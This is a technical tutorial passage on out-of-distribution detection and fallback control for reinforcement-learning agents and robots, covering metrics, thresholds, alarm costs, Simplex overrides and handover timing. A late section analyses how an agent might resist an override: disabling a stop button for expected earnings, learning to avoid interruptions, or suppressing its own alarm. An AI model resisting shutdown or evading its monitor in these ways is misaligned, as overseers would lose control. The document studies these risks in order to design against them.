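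Counting each step as an independent sample, instead of each run, makes a measured alarm rate look far more certain than it is. Twenty runs with 334 steps each after the fault contain 6,680 steps. If all the steps were independent, the alarm rate would have a standard error of at most 0.6 percentage points. If only the 20 runs are independent, the standard error can reach 11 points.

Even runs may not be independent. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) tested failure monitors for simulated robot arms on 481 variants of ten tasks. It estimated the extra robot resets from using one monitor, with a 95% interval of 0.03 to 0.14 when it treated the runs as independent. The interval widened to 0.02 to 0.28 when it allowed for variants of the same task behaving alike.

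Two quick checks can find mistakes in the test program itself. A fault injector set to zero severity should reproduce the clean run exactly, and shuffling the recorded actions should not change the scores of a detector that reads only states. Mittag and colleagues ran both checks before trusting their results.

### Scores that drift with time

Suppose a detector ignores its input and returns the current step number as its anomaly score. A tester runs it on a 500-step flight with a fault that starts at step 166, and labels the steps before the fault ID and the rest OOD. Every OOD step scores higher than every ID step, so the AUROC is a perfect 1, even though the score doesn't depend on the fault.

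Real detectors can have a weaker form of this problem. A lander's data change as it descends, touches the ground and comes to rest, so its anomaly score may rise or fall even without a fault. This is called time confounding because the test mixes the effect of the fault with the effect of time.

A null baseline measures how much score drift alone affects the AUROC. The tester takes flights with no faults, labels the steps from 166 onwards as faulty anyway, and computes the AUROC. A detector whose scores don't drift should get about 0.5. In OOD-RL-Bench, Mittag and colleagues found that the Lyapunov detector scored 0.812 and five others, including PEDM, scored between 0.64 and 0.68. KDE scored 0.376 because its scores tended to fall during a flight, so the ordinary comparison would make it look worse than it is.

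To remove the effect of time, Mittag and colleagues compare the scores after the onset of a fault with matched-time negatives, which are the scores of a clean flight at the same steps. The detector that returns the step number then gives both flights identical scores, so its AUROC drops to 0.5. The Lyapunov detector's average AUROC over the nine injected faults fell from 0.901 to 0.539, while PEDM's fell only from 0.935 to 0.874. The Lyapunov detector had therefore looked nearly as good as PEDM mostly because of drift.

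A simpler correction subtracts the null result:

adjusted AUROC = raw AUROC − null AUROC + 0.5

This adjustment gives 0.589 for the Lyapunov detector, reasonably close to its matched-time result. For PEDM it gives between 0.76 and 0.80, well below 0.874, because AUROCs don't add up in this way. Mittag and colleagues recommend the adjusted figure only as a diagnostic, but it is still useful when a tester has clean runs and can't pair them with shifted ones.

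Drift can also inflate the measured benefit of a change to a detector. In an early test with one policy and no matched clean scores, Mittag and colleagues found that giving their detector the agent's actions raised its AUROC by 0.09. In a later study with matched scores and ten policies per environment, the gain was 0.01. Eight of the fifteen detectors in that later study, including PEDM and their own ACTI, could distinguish the early part of a clean run from the late part. *DEEDEE* labels the steps before and after a fault in the same episode, so its AUROCs could also partly reflect drift.

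Flights matched by time can still be in different phases. If a fault slows the descent, the faulty lander may still be in the air at step 300 when the clean one has landed, and a detector may respond to that difference. Mittag and colleagues deliberately include these differences because the fault caused them. But a tester who wants to know whether the detector responds to the fault itself also needs to compare flights in the same phase.

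Run length can cause a similar error when a test labels whole runs. In the robot tests by Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues, every failed run lasted until the 220-step limit, while successful ones ended sooner, so a score that measured only run length reached an AUROC of 1.000. One of their monitors measures the time since the arm last moved by more than a centimetre. Its AUROC was 0.979 over whole runs but only 0.637 over just the early part of each run.

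### Good rankings and late alarms

A detector can rank shifted steps above clean ones and still leave most of the shifted steps below its alarm threshold. In OOD-RL-Bench, PEDM had the best average AUROC but took an average of 271.9 steps to raise an alarm, out of the 334 steps left after the fault began. The window statistics had the second-best average AUROC and took an average of 49.2 steps. When a fault made every movement larger, PEDM had an AUROC of 0.927 and took 297.3 steps, compared with 0.899 and 26.9 steps for the window statistics.

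PEDM was slow to raise an alarm because Mittag and colleagues set its threshold at the highest score in a set of clean validation runs. A single odd transition in those runs is enough to raise the threshold above the scores of most faulty steps. Most of the other detectors used a high percentile of the clean scores instead, so the differences in delay partly reflect how the thresholds were set.

In the later study, nearly every detector used the 95th percentile of clean scores:

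| Detector | Mean delay, first benchmark | Mean delay, later study |
|---|---|---|
| PEDM | 271.9 steps | 12.5 steps |
| Window statistics | 49.2 | 38.9 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 108.9 | 53.1 |
| CUSUM | 145.5 | 182.5 |
| Lyapunov divergence | 261.6 | 225.3 |

The columns come from different faults and environments, so the threshold explains only part of the change. The shorter delay also came with more false alarms, with PEDM raising an alarm on 4.9% of clean steps, or about 25 steps in a clean 500-step run.

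With so many false alarms, some of the quick detections may be luck. If a detector flagged 5% of steps at random, its first alarm would come after about 20 steps on average, with or without a fault. Real detectors' alarms tend to cluster, which makes the wait longer. This may be why CUSUM and the Lyapunov detector took so long even though they, too, flagged about 5% of clean steps. A tester can measure the effect of luck by taking the matching clean runs and counting the steps to the first false alarm, starting from the step where the fault begins in the faulty runs.

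Averaging scores over time also delays detection. The 20-step average that raised ACTI's AUROC by 0.040 lengthened its delay from 2.2 to 6.2 steps.

A mean delay can hide misses. Mittag and colleagues record a run without an alarm as an alarm at the last step, so a detector that always raises an alarm after 271 steps has the same mean delay as one that raises it after 20 steps in a fifth of runs and never in the rest. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) averages only over the failures that a detector caught, and warns that a detector with very few alarms can then look fast. Reporting the share of missed runs and the median delay in the other runs avoids both problems.

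Testers should count alarms raised before the failure begins separately. In *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026), a failed run counts as detected if the score is above the threshold at any checked point after the failure begins. Under this rule, a detector that raises an alarm at every step is credited with detecting every failure immediately. In use, the operator would have responded to the first alarm, before the failure began, so a tester should record that alarm as false.

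### Two meanings of the same false-positive rate

Mittag and colleagues and Wu and colleagues both report the false-positive rate at 95% true-positive rate, but they treat opposite classes as positive:

| | OOD-RL-Bench | GEM |
|---|---|---|
| Positive class | Anomalous steps | Familiar tasks |
| What the threshold guarantees in the test | 95% of anomalous steps raise an alarm | 95% of familiar tasks run |
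| What the false-positive rate measures | Clean steps that raise an alarm | Unfamiliar tasks that run without an alarm |
| Example | 17.0% for PEDM when movements are 2.2 times normal | 48.9% for the best existing detector on smartphones |

The 17.0% false-alarm rate means about 85 false alarms in a clean 500-step flight. The 48.9% miss rate means that the agent attempts nearly half of the unfamiliar tasks it receives. Because these rates measure different errors, the lower number doesn't show that PEDM is the better detector.

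Under both conventions a useless detector gets about 95%, and the two figures are equal if the ID and OOD scores follow normal distributions with the same spread. They can differ greatly when the OOD scores are more spread out. Suppose ID scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and OOD scores have mean 4 and standard deviation 3. To catch 95% of OOD cases, the threshold must drop to −0.94, and 83% of ID cases then raise an alarm. To accept 95% of ID cases, the threshold must be 1.64, and the detector then misses 22% of OOD cases. A few OOD cases that are very hard to detect are enough to make the first figure much worse, but they hardly change the second.

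An operator can set a GEM-type threshold from clean data alone. The OOD-RL-Bench type requires scores from the fault itself, and Mittag and colleagues compute a separate threshold for each disturbed run. This is a fair way to compare detectors, but no deployed detector could use thresholds set this way.

### From steps to runs

A false-alarm rate of 0.1% per step sounds low. If the steps are independent, the probability that a clean 500-step run has at least one false alarm is

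1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ = 0.39

so 39% of clean runs would be interrupted. To bring this down to 5%, the rate per step would have to be about 0.01%.

Because real scores come in clusters, a builder can't calculate the share of runs with a false alarm from the false-alarm rate per step. In 500-step runs, a rate of 0.1% per step gives an average of half a false alarm per run. Those alarms could be spread over many runs, or they could all occur in 1% of runs, with 50 in each.

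The builder can avoid the problem by setting the threshold on the highest score in each clean calibration run, as DEXTER+C does. If n is the number of calibration runs and α is the acceptable share of clean runs with a false alarm, the threshold is the maximum at position

⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

when the maxima are sorted in ascending order, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The surgical-robot study uses 19 runs and α = 0.05, which gives position 19, the largest of the maxima. If a new clean run comes from the same process, it has a 1 in 20 chance of exceeding the other 19. For a rate of 1%, the builder needs at least 99 clean runs.

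The 5% false-alarm rate is an average over all the sets of 19 clean runs that the builder might have collected, and the rate for a particular set can be higher. If all 19 maxima fall below the level that 10% of clean runs exceed, the true false-alarm rate will be above 10%. The probability of this is 0.9¹⁹, or 14%, and the only way to reduce it is to collect more clean runs.

If scores drift during a run, a constant threshold is too strict in some phases and too loose in others. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) and *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) use thresholds that change during the run, while still limiting the share of clean runs with a false alarm. Comparing each score with scores from clean runs at the same step has a similar effect, and shortened ACTI's delay by about 16 steps.

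*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) also tests a separate threshold for each step, without taking the maximum over the run. This catches failures more readily but causes more false alarms, since every step adds another chance to exceed a threshold. To reduce false alarms, the paper's detector, FIPER, requires both an unusual observation and uncertainty about the action, and it still caught 91% of failures.

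Another option is to wait for several high scores in a row. The detector in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) raises an alarm only when the score stays above the threshold for three frames. This prevents alarms from a single noisy frame but delays the warning slightly. The false-alarm rate will be wrong unless the builder applies the same rule to the calibration runs.

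All of these limits depend on clean runs in deployment resembling the calibration runs. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues aimed for a 5% false-alarm rate with a monitor that reads a robot policy's hidden activations. On tasks held out of the monitor's training, it raised false alarms in 26.5% of successful runs. A change of task, season or customer can therefore make a threshold obsolete even if the detector works as before, so operators should keep measuring the false-alarm rate after deployment.

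The builder can instead limit misses. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) collects states that a person judged dangerous for the robot and sets the threshold so that the system misses at most a chosen share of them. If 20% of runs become dangerous and the operator tolerates danger without warning in 1% of all runs, the permitted miss rate is 1% / 20% = 5%. The limit applies only to dangers like those the person labelled, and lowering the miss rate can increase false alarms.

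### How many alarms are real

Suppose 1% of runs are shifted, and a detector raises an alarm in 95% of the shifted runs and 5% of the clean ones. Of 10,000 runs, 100 are shifted and 95 of them set off an alarm. The other 9,900 are clean and produce 495 false alarms. Only 95 of the 590 alarms, or about 16%, are real.

The share depends strongly on how common shifts are. The table assumes that the detector catches 95% of shifted runs:

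| Shifted runs | Real alarms, 5% false-alarm rate | 1% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 91% | 99% |
| 1% | 16% | 49% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 9% | 49% |

The middle column uses the rate at which Feng and colleagues compared their monitors. On a test set with equal numbers of shifted and clean runs, 95% of the first detector's alarms would be real, so precision from a balanced benchmark is a poor guide to the share of real alarms an operator will see in daily use. AUROC has the opposite limitation, because it stays the same however rare the shifts are.

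False alarms accumulate over a run. If each step independently has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, 39% of clean 500-step runs will have at least one. If 1% of runs are shifted, only about 2% of the runs with an alarm are shifted. People who have to check 50 flagged runs to find one that is shifted may soon stop checking carefully.

A low share of real alarms can still be acceptable. If 16% of alarms are real, there are about 5.2 false alarms for each real one, so responding to every alarm is worthwhile if the benefit of catching a shift is more than about 5.2 times the loss from a false alarm.

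### Choosing a threshold by its costs

Let p be the share of shifted runs, m the share of those that the detector misses, f the share of clean runs with a false alarm, and D the mean delay in steps before a real alarm. If a miss costs C_miss, a false alarm costs C_false and each step of delay costs C_delay, the expected cost per run is

p [m · C_miss + (1 − m) · D · C_delay] + (1 − p) · f · C_false

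In a hypothetical example, 1% of a shop agent's runs are out of distribution. A miss costs €1,000, a false alarm costs €20 in employee time, and each step of delay costs €2.

| Threshold | Missed | False alarms | Mean delay | Cost per 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2% | 30% | 5 steps | €6,238 |
| Medium | 10% | 5% | 20 steps | €2,350 |
| High | 40% | 0.5% | 80 steps | €5,059 |
| No detector | 100% | 0% | None | €10,000 |

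The medium threshold is the cheapest here. If a miss cost €10,000, the low threshold would be cheapest. If a miss cost €1,000 but a false alarm cost €250, the high one would be cheapest, and the medium threshold would cost more than having no detector.

Maximising the Youden index would select the medium threshold in all three cases, because the index does not take into account costs or how rare shifts are. Leaving delay aside, this method minimises the expected cost only if p · C_miss equals (1 − p) · C_false. When 1% of runs are shifted, a miss would have to cost 99 times as much as a false alarm.

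Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculated the highest false-alarm rate at which a monitor saves anything. After an alarm, the robot stops and starts the task again. They count the cost in resets and assume that a typical successful run takes time worth 0.1 resets. For one robot policy, 13.7% of runs failed, and the monitor that checks whether the arm has moved caught 87.9% of those failures. It raised the alarm at step 133 of 220 on average, which saved 87 steps, or 0.09 resets. A false alarm cost 1.24 resets, including the new attempt. The break-even rate is

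(0.137 / 0.863) × 0.879 × 0.09 / 1.24 = 0.01

The highest tolerable false-alarm rate was about 1% of successful runs, but the monitor raised false alarms in 7.25%. Even for a detector that recognised every failure at the first step, the limit would be only about 3%. A rule that stopped every run at step 168, regardless of what the robot was doing, had almost the same cost as never stopping. When the researchers chose thresholds by cost instead of aiming for 5% false alarms, five of the eight combinations of monitor and response raised no alarms in the test.

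The allowed false-alarm rate is so low because a failure in this model only wastes time. None of the simulated robots broke anything, and all would have stopped at the time limit. Many more false alarms could be acceptable for a robot that might drop a glass or hurt someone. The monitors also did better where failures were more common. With a weakened policy that failed in 34% of runs, one monitor did reduce the total time lost.

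Estimates of the harm from false alarms and missed detections are often rough, especially for rare accidents, so the builder should try a range of values. If the same threshold gives the least expected harm across most of the range, the exact values matter little. Otherwise, the person responsible for the system should choose the threshold, because the choice depends on how much harm is acceptable.

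### Reporting checklist

- The numbers of policies, seeds and runs used for fitting, threshold setting and testing
- The length of the runs, the onset and size of each fault, and whether the tester applied it live or to stored data
- The rule for the threshold, and whether anyone used OOD cases to choose it or any other setting
- AUROC for each kind and size of shift, against clean scores from the same steps
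- The null baseline on clean runs, and the score of a detector that only counts steps
- The false-positive rate at 95% true-positive rate, with the positive class named
- False alarms per clean run as well as per step
- The share of shifted runs without an alarm, the median delay in the others, and the number of alarms before the onset
- Intervals computed over runs, policies or tasks
- The expected share of real alarms for a stated share of shifted runs
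- The assumed costs of a miss, a false alarm and a late alarm, with the cost of using no detector

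## Letting an outside controller take over after an alarm

An alarm prevents harm only if it leads to an override, meaning that a person or another program stops, replaces or corrects the agent's action. A builder has to plan the whole chain before deployment. For a delivery robot and the shop's refund agent, it might look like this:

| Decision | Delivery robot | Shop agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the alarm | A program on the robot | The program that runs tool calls, then an employee |
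| What the alarm blocks | The policy's motor commands | Refunds and other calls that change something |
| What acts instead | A braking routine | A queue that holds the refund |
| When the agent regains control | After a slow test drive | After the employee checks the account |

The behaviour in the third row is the fallback policy. The shop agent can keep looking up orders while its refunds wait, so an alarm doesn't have to stop all of the agent's work.

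Relying only on a person to respond to an alarm is often a poor choice. People are slow compared with a moving robot, and Mittag and colleagues warn that false alarms can train operators to disregard alerts. An automatic fallback can act first, which gives a person time to decide what to do next.

### The Simplex architecture

Simplex is a control design for machines whose main controller is too complex to verify. Engineers first used it to test new controllers on safety-critical systems. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) lists its three parts: a high-performance controller without safety guarantees, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that decides which one controls the machine. For a reinforcement learning agent, the learned policy is the high-performance controller.

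The safe controller only has to maintain or recover safety, not finish the task, which makes it simple enough to verify (*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, 2026). *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which keeps aircraft from flying into the ground. Its safe controller is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls it up.

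Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, describe a wheeled rover whose safe controller brakes as hard as it can. At speed v and maximum deceleration a, the rover needs a distance of

d = v² / (2a)

to stop. Braking prevents a collision only if it starts while d is shorter than the distance to the nearest obstacle. The states in which this holds form the recoverable region, and the monitor must switch controllers before the rover leaves it.

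Some useful fallbacks, such as neural networks, are hard to verify. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proved that checks during operation can replace advance verification of the fallback. In one of its case studies, groups of F-16 aircraft provably avoided collisions under neural-network control, even though the networks sometimes gave unsafe commands.

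These guarantees depend on a correct model of the machine and its surroundings. Desai, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) tested *SOTER*, a Simplex-based programming framework for robots, on a surveillance drone with no wind and with fixed obstacles at known positions. They also assumed that the drone's position estimate was accurate within known bounds. A shift can break any of these assumptions, and the monitor would then calculate the recoverable region wrongly. An OOD detector is useful alongside a Simplex monitor because it can signal that the model no longer fits.

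### The timing condition

A fallback works only if it takes over while the agent is still in a recoverable state:

detection delay + handover time < time until the state is unrecoverable

All three times are easiest to compare when measured from the start of the shift. The deadline comes before the accident because the fallback needs time to work.

Desai and colleagues build this condition into their monitor, which checks the machine every Δ seconds. It switches to the safe controller if any possible series of commands could make the machine unsafe within the next 2Δ seconds. Checking only Δ seconds ahead would not be enough, because the machine could pass one check and be about to become unsafe at the next. With 2Δ, at least Δ seconds remain at the next check, and the safe controller runs at least once in that time.

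In an invented example, the delivery robot drives at 4 m/s towards a stack of crates. When it is 5 m away, a distribution shift begins and its policy fails to slow down. The detector scores the data ten times a second and raises an alarm after three high scores in a row, so its delay is 0.3 seconds. Handing control to the brakes takes another 0.1 seconds. The robot can brake at 4 m/s² on a dry floor and 2 m/s² on a wet one.

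| Floor and speed | Braking distance | Time until unrecoverable | Time needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, 4 m/s | 2.00 m | 0.75 s | 0.4 s | Stops 1.40 m from the crates |
| Wet, 4 m/s | 4.00 m | 0.25 s | 0.4 s | Hits the crates at about 1.5 m/s |
| Wet, 3 m/s | 2.25 m | 0.92 s | 0.4 s | Stops 1.55 m from the crates |

In the first row, the robot can travel 5 − 2 = 3 m before it must start to brake, which takes 3/4 = 0.75 seconds. The wet floor makes the policy unreliable and weakens the fallback. A builder who had measured braking only on dry floors would expect the alarm to come in time, but the deadline on the wet floor is 0.25 seconds. Driving more slowly helps more than a faster detector would, because even an instant alarm would leave only 0.15 seconds to spare at 4 m/s.

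A robot moving at 4 m/s would travel 20 m in the five seconds an employee might need to understand an alarm and take the controls. A slow decision-maker can help only if the fallback options stay open while it decides. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) presents AESOP, a system designed to keep those options open for drones. A fast detector compares text descriptions of what the drone observes with descriptions from normal flights. If it raises an alarm, a large language model decides whether the situation is dangerous and which landing site or holding area to use. Until the answer arrives, the drone follows a path from which it can still reach every option offered to the model, which usually slows it down.

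In 500 simulated scenarios, AESOP always reached the place the language model chose. A planner that ignored the model's response time succeeded in 23% of cases, and one that looked for an escape route only after the alarm succeeded in 15%. The simulations assumed the model would answer within 1.5 seconds, but GPT-4 took an average of 18.9 seconds when the researchers timed it over a network connection with step-by-step reasoning. AESOP's guarantee holds only if the model answers within the time limit set by the builder, so a drone using GPT-4 this way would have to keep its escape routes within reach for much longer.

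### When stopping is unsafe

Suppose the same robot starts to cross a dry road 6 m wide at 4 m/s, and a van will reach the crossing in two seconds. Without stopping, the robot would be across in 1.5 seconds. If a shift begins as it enters the road, it travels 1.6 m before the alarm sounds and the brakes engage, and another 2 m while stopping. The fallback that protected it from the crates now leaves it 3.6 m into the road, in front of the van.

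In a 2022 robotics paper, Sinha and colleagues say builders should show that a fallback adds no new hazards, such as a drone landing on a busy road. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) therefore does not assume that any one fallback is safe everywhere, and adjusts the drone's normal flight to keep a safe landing area within reach.

A poor fallback can be worse than none. *SafeExplorer* (2026) presents a method for training robots with the help of a recovery policy. In tests on Walker2D, a simulated walking robot, it reports about three times as many falls when that policy was too weak as with PPO, a standard training method. These falls happened during training, but a fallback in deployment has the same problem if it can't keep the robot upright.

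Stopping a software agent halfway through a task can also do harm. If the shop agent cancels an order and an alarm then blocks the refund, the customer has neither the goods nor the money. The fallback should therefore undo the cancellation or pass the unfinished case to an employee.

### Returning control

In the traditional Simplex design, the safe controller keeps control permanently once it takes over. This is acceptable for an aircraft that can land and wait for an engineer, but it means every false alarm ends the mission.

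Desai and colleagues return control once the machine is well inside the safe region, where no series of commands could make it unsafe within 2Δ seconds. Phan and colleagues suggest simulating the learned controller for some number of steps and handing control back if it would not trigger another switch. Both rules prevent rapid switching between controllers because they are stricter than waiting for the danger signal to disappear.

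When an OOD detector's alarm stops, that is only weak evidence that the shift has ended. Once the delivery robot has stopped on the wet floor, its readings look like those of any parked robot, so its anomaly score falls. If control then returned to the agent automatically, the robot would speed up and slide again. A slow test drive would show whether the robot brakes as the dynamics model predicts.

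An override can also be much shorter. *SEVI* (2026) checks each action that a robot's learned policy proposes. If the action looks risky, or there is too little data to judge its risk, a recovery policy chooses the robot's actions until the learned policy's proposals pass the check again.

### Tests with a working fallback

*Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation for Tactical Decision-Making in Intersections* (Hoel, Tram and Sjöberg, 2020) trained a simulated car to cross junctions. Ten neural networks estimated the value of each possible action, such as going first or following another car. The car considered only actions on which the networks roughly agreed, meaning that the standard deviation of their estimates was below 0.2 times the mean, and chose the one with the highest average value. If no action qualified, it gave way and could brake twice as hard as usual.

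This removed all collisions in situations like those in training and most collisions in unfamiliar ones. But a car that gives way too often may never cross, so collision counts should be read alongside the share of cars that reach the other side.

*Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026) measured the trade-off more closely on a simulated power network. An agent controlled its generators, batteries and transformer. When several copies of the agent's value estimate disagreed strongly, a conventional optimisation program took over and chose the cheapest action that respected the network's limits. The researchers set the threshold with examples of states in which the agent had performed badly:

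| Harmful calibration states that the threshold could miss | Test episodes that used the fallback | Excess constraint cost removed in critical states |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.8% | 94.0% |
| 20% | 61.5% | 88.0% |

Constraint cost measures violations of the network's limits, and the excess is the amount above a strong reference policy's cost. At the stricter threshold, the fallback also recovered 90.7% of the lost reward. It improved both safety and performance, but it ran in most of the test episodes.

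The same experiment shows that a detector can identify unfamiliar data well but be poor at predicting how much reward the agent loses. Four ordinary novelty detectors, including KDE and Mahalanobis distance, had AUROCs between 0.967 and 0.977, close to the agent's uncertainty score at 0.971 to 0.986. But the uncertainty score had a rank correlation of 0.61 with lost reward, while the novelty scores had correlations between −0.16 and −0.22. If resources limit a fallback to the worst cases, the novelty scores would be a poor way to select them.

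### Alarms that come too late

Haider and colleagues asked whether detectors would warn early enough to prevent accidents with their simulated robot arm. They replayed each run with a dangerous fall (from more than 10 cm) and checked whether each detector had raised an alarm by the last step at which freezing the arm would have prevented the fall. They did not connect any detector to the arm.

They tested the single-state detector, PEDM, and a recurrent network that predicts several future states. All three used the 99th percentile of clean scores as their threshold. The arm loses one point of reward for each step the box is not at its target. With the normal box, it averaged −7.0 and had no dangerous falls in 100 runs.

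| Change, 100 runs each | Average reward | Dangerous falls | Preventable by freezing | In time: single state | In time: recurrent network | In time: PEDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box twice as large | −48.5 | 52 | 51 | 43 | 49 | 51 |
| Box 20 times as heavy | −19.4 | 30 | 30 | 3 | 4 | 13 |
| Sphere instead of box | −34.0 | 36 | 32 | 21 | 25 | 29 |
| Box near the table's edge | −20.2 | 12 | 11 | 11 | 8 | 9 |
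| Box moving sideways | −47.0 | 68 | 27 | 12 | 22 | 20 |

The last three columns convert the published percentages into numbers of falls. Altogether, PEDM raised an alarm in time for 122 of the 198 falls. This estimates how many falls PEDM could have prevented, assuming that freezing the arm earlier than necessary is also safe.

That assumption is doubtful for the moving box. Freezing prevented only 27 of its 68 falls, probably because the box can slide off the table even when the arm is still. An early alarm might even cause a fall by freezing an arm that would have caught the box in time.

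The usual detection scores gave little sign of these problems. On the moving box, all three detectors had AUROCs of 0.95 or higher. On the sphere, the single-state detector scored 0.97 but caught 21 of the 36 falls in time, and PEDM scored 0.98 but caught 29. The average warning needed ranged from 10 steps for the box near the edge to 20 for the moving box, so no single limit on detection delay would suit every change.

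PEDM often raised false alarms, flagging 227 of the 302 altered runs that had no dangerous fall. Of the 100 runs in which the box started near the edge, 88 had no dangerous fall, and PEDM flagged 46 of those. Only 11 of the 100 runs failed at the task, so at least 35 of the 46 would have delivered the box. Haider and colleagues did not measure reward with the fallback active, but freezing the arm before delivery in those 35 runs could only have lowered it.

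These results support using OOD detection to prevent some accidents. However, the benefit depends on the kind of change, and the detector doesn't distinguish dangerous unfamiliar situations from harmless ones. A second check that assesses danger, like the language model in AESOP, could reduce needless interruptions if it is fast enough.

### Shutting down whenever the input is unfamiliar

A stricter proposal is to stop the agent every time it leaves its training distribution. A participant in the LessWrong discussion *Is there a ML agent that abandons it's utility function out-of-distribution* presents this as a solution to many problems in AI alignment. The discussion concerns agents that keep their abilities in a new situation but pursue the wrong goal there. The argument is that an agent that never acts in new situations can't do harm in them.

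The participant describes a factory robot that drops a part and opens an emergency exit while trying to retrieve it. An autoencoder has learned to compress images of the factory, but it can't compress the daylight and open sky well. The reconstruction error therefore exceeds a threshold, and a simpler controller stops the robot.

Another participant objects that some unfamiliar situations compress well. Suppose the factory installs a new machine that contains its own AI. If it looks and moves much like the old machines, the autoencoder raises no alarm, but the robot has never worked with another AI and could behave badly around it. The autoencoder may also compress a new situation into the same code as a different one, which hides the difference that matters.

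The proposal's defender then suggests adding up the robot's prediction errors over time and stopping the robot when the total is unusually high. This could detect a new machine that behaves unexpectedly. The defender also suggests adding the surprising examples to the training data, with a person approving each update. Without that approval, a robot could stop outside the door, learn to treat the outdoors as familiar, and continue a little further each time.

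Better compression does not solve the problem of false alarms. A factory's lighting, packaging and staff change all the time, and the tests on the robot arm show how often a detector can flag runs in which no accident occurs. If every alarm causes a shutdown, the operators will be tempted to raise the threshold or switch the detector off.

The rule also does not protect against harmful behaviour in familiar states. For example, an agent may learn in training to approve doubtful refunds because this closes cases quickly. A detector built from the agent's own logs would classify every such refund as normal.

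Shutting down on unfamiliar input is still a reasonable final safeguard for a machine that can stop safely and rarely encounters anything new, such as a robot arm behind a fence. But it gives little reason to trust an agent whose goals may be wrong.

### Whether an agent would resist

A trained lander policy with fixed weights cannot resist an override, because it only sends engine commands and the monitor controls whether they reach the engines. An agent could resist if it keeps learning from runs that include overrides, or if it makes plans and has tools that affect the monitor.

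In 2016, Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong studied agents that learn while people interrupt them. They called an agent safely interruptible if it still learns the behaviour that would be best without interruptions. In one of their examples, a robot can sort boxes indoors or get more reward by fetching boxes from outside. When it rains, which is often, a person switches the robot off and carries it in. The robot may learn to stay indoors because the interruptions make going out less rewarding.

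Suppose a robot earns 1 for fetching a box from outside and 0.6 for sorting indoors, and a person interrupts half its trips outside, which then earn nothing. With Sarsa, which updates its estimates using the actions the robot actually took, the estimated value of going out falls to 0.5 and the robot stays indoors. Q-learning updates its estimates using the best next action, whether or not the robot took it, so the estimate stays at 1 and the robot keeps fetching boxes. Orseau and Armstrong showed that Q-learning is safely interruptible under certain conditions, including enough uninterrupted exploration, and that a small change gives Sarsa the same property.

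Overrides during training can also make an agent depend on them. Phan and colleagues used two learning algorithms to train controllers to balance a pendulum. When a safe action replaced each dangerous one and became the training example, all the resulting controllers gave dangerous commands in all 1,000 test runs. Controllers gave no dangerous commands in testing if they were instead trained with a penalty for each dangerous command and an immediate end to the run.

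An agent that plans ahead may have a reason to block an override even if it has never experienced one. Suppose an agent earns €10 an hour in a ten-hour shift, and there is a 50% chance that an operator will stop it after the first hour. Its expected earnings are €55 if it leaves the stop button working and €99 if it can pay €1 to disable the button, so an agent that maximises expected earnings would disable it.

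The off-switch game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016, shows how uncertainty can remove this motive. A robot can act, switch itself off, or wait for a person to allow or stop the action. Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting then has an expected value of 2, and switching off is worth 0. If the person knows the action's true value and stops it only when it is bad, waiting has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6, so the robot prefers to wait.

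If the robot is certain that the action is worth +10, waiting gains nothing. If it also thinks the person stops good actions 5% of the time, waiting is worth 9.5, so the robot prefers to act. This is a serious limitation for OOD cases, because an agent can be confidently wrong in an unfamiliar situation, and its confidence would then weaken its reason to accept an override it needs.

Another approach trains the agent to have no preference about how long it runs, and to compare its options separately for each possible stopping time. In the ten-hour example, leaving the button alone earns €10 instead of €9 if the agent stops after one hour, and €100 instead of €99 if it runs for ten. The agent therefore has no reason to pay to disable the button. But it would have to learn these preferences in training, so a builder would need to test whether they hold outside the training distribution.

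### A detector inside the agent or outside it

The alarm can also be part of the agent's beliefs. In one theoretical design, the agent assigns a small prior probability to the hypothesis that all its assumptions are wrong and it should shut down immediately. Evidence against its usual assumptions makes this hypothesis more probable. The agent shuts down when it judges it likely enough that its user would confirm the hypothesis if asked.

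If the starting probability is 0.0001 and an observation is 1,000 times more likely under this hypothesis than under the usual assumptions, the probability rises to about 9%. A second, independent observation of the same strength raises it to 99%. Observations can favour the hypothesis only if it makes predictions about them. The design also fails if the user would recognise the problem only after the harm. It requires an agent that assigns explicit probabilities to its hypotheses, which ordinary neural network policies don't do.

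A detector inside the agent can read the agent's plans and activations, so it may detect a problem before the agent acts. But it can make the same mistakes as the agent. If a misleading web page causes the shop agent to treat a refund as legitimate, the same page may cause the detector to classify the situation as normal. An agent that learned to avoid interruptions could also learn to suppress its own alarm.

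An outside detector can use independent evidence, such as the shop's account balance or a second sensor on the robot. Engineers can test it separately and keep it unchanged when they update the agent. However, it may detect a bad plan only when the agent starts to carry it out, which leaves less time to respond.

An outside program can make the final decision about who has control, even if it relies on the agent's activations or on an alarm the agent raises. The agent should have no permission to change that program, its threshold or its logs.

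The switch also needs a safe default for when the detector fails. In the shop, the payment program can require a recent "no alarm" message before each refund, so that refunds wait if the detector crashes. If the delivery robot loses the signal, it should start the fallback that suits its location, such as driving to the far kerb if it is on a road crossing.

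## Having the agent ask for help or stop

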